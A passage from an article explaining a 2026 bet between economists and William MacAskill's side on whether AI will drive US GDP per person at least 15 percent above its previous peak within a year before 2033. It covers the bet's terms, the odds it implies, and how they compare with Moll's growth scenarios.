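In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho backed Moll's view by staking $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and the bet will count only humans in the population even if statisticians start including AI systems.

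At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. If all five cared only about the expected payout, MacAskill's side would have to put the chance above 20 percent, and Moll's side below it. The stakes are only a rough guide to their beliefs, because the bet is also publicity for a cause, and winnings matter less to people who have just become much richer.

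The threshold is also much higher than Moll's own baseline. The extreme scenario would just clear it in 2030, and the substantial one would fall far short. Moll would win the bet if growth rose to 9 percent and stayed there, even though the economy would be growing about twice as fast as he and Imas think reasonable.
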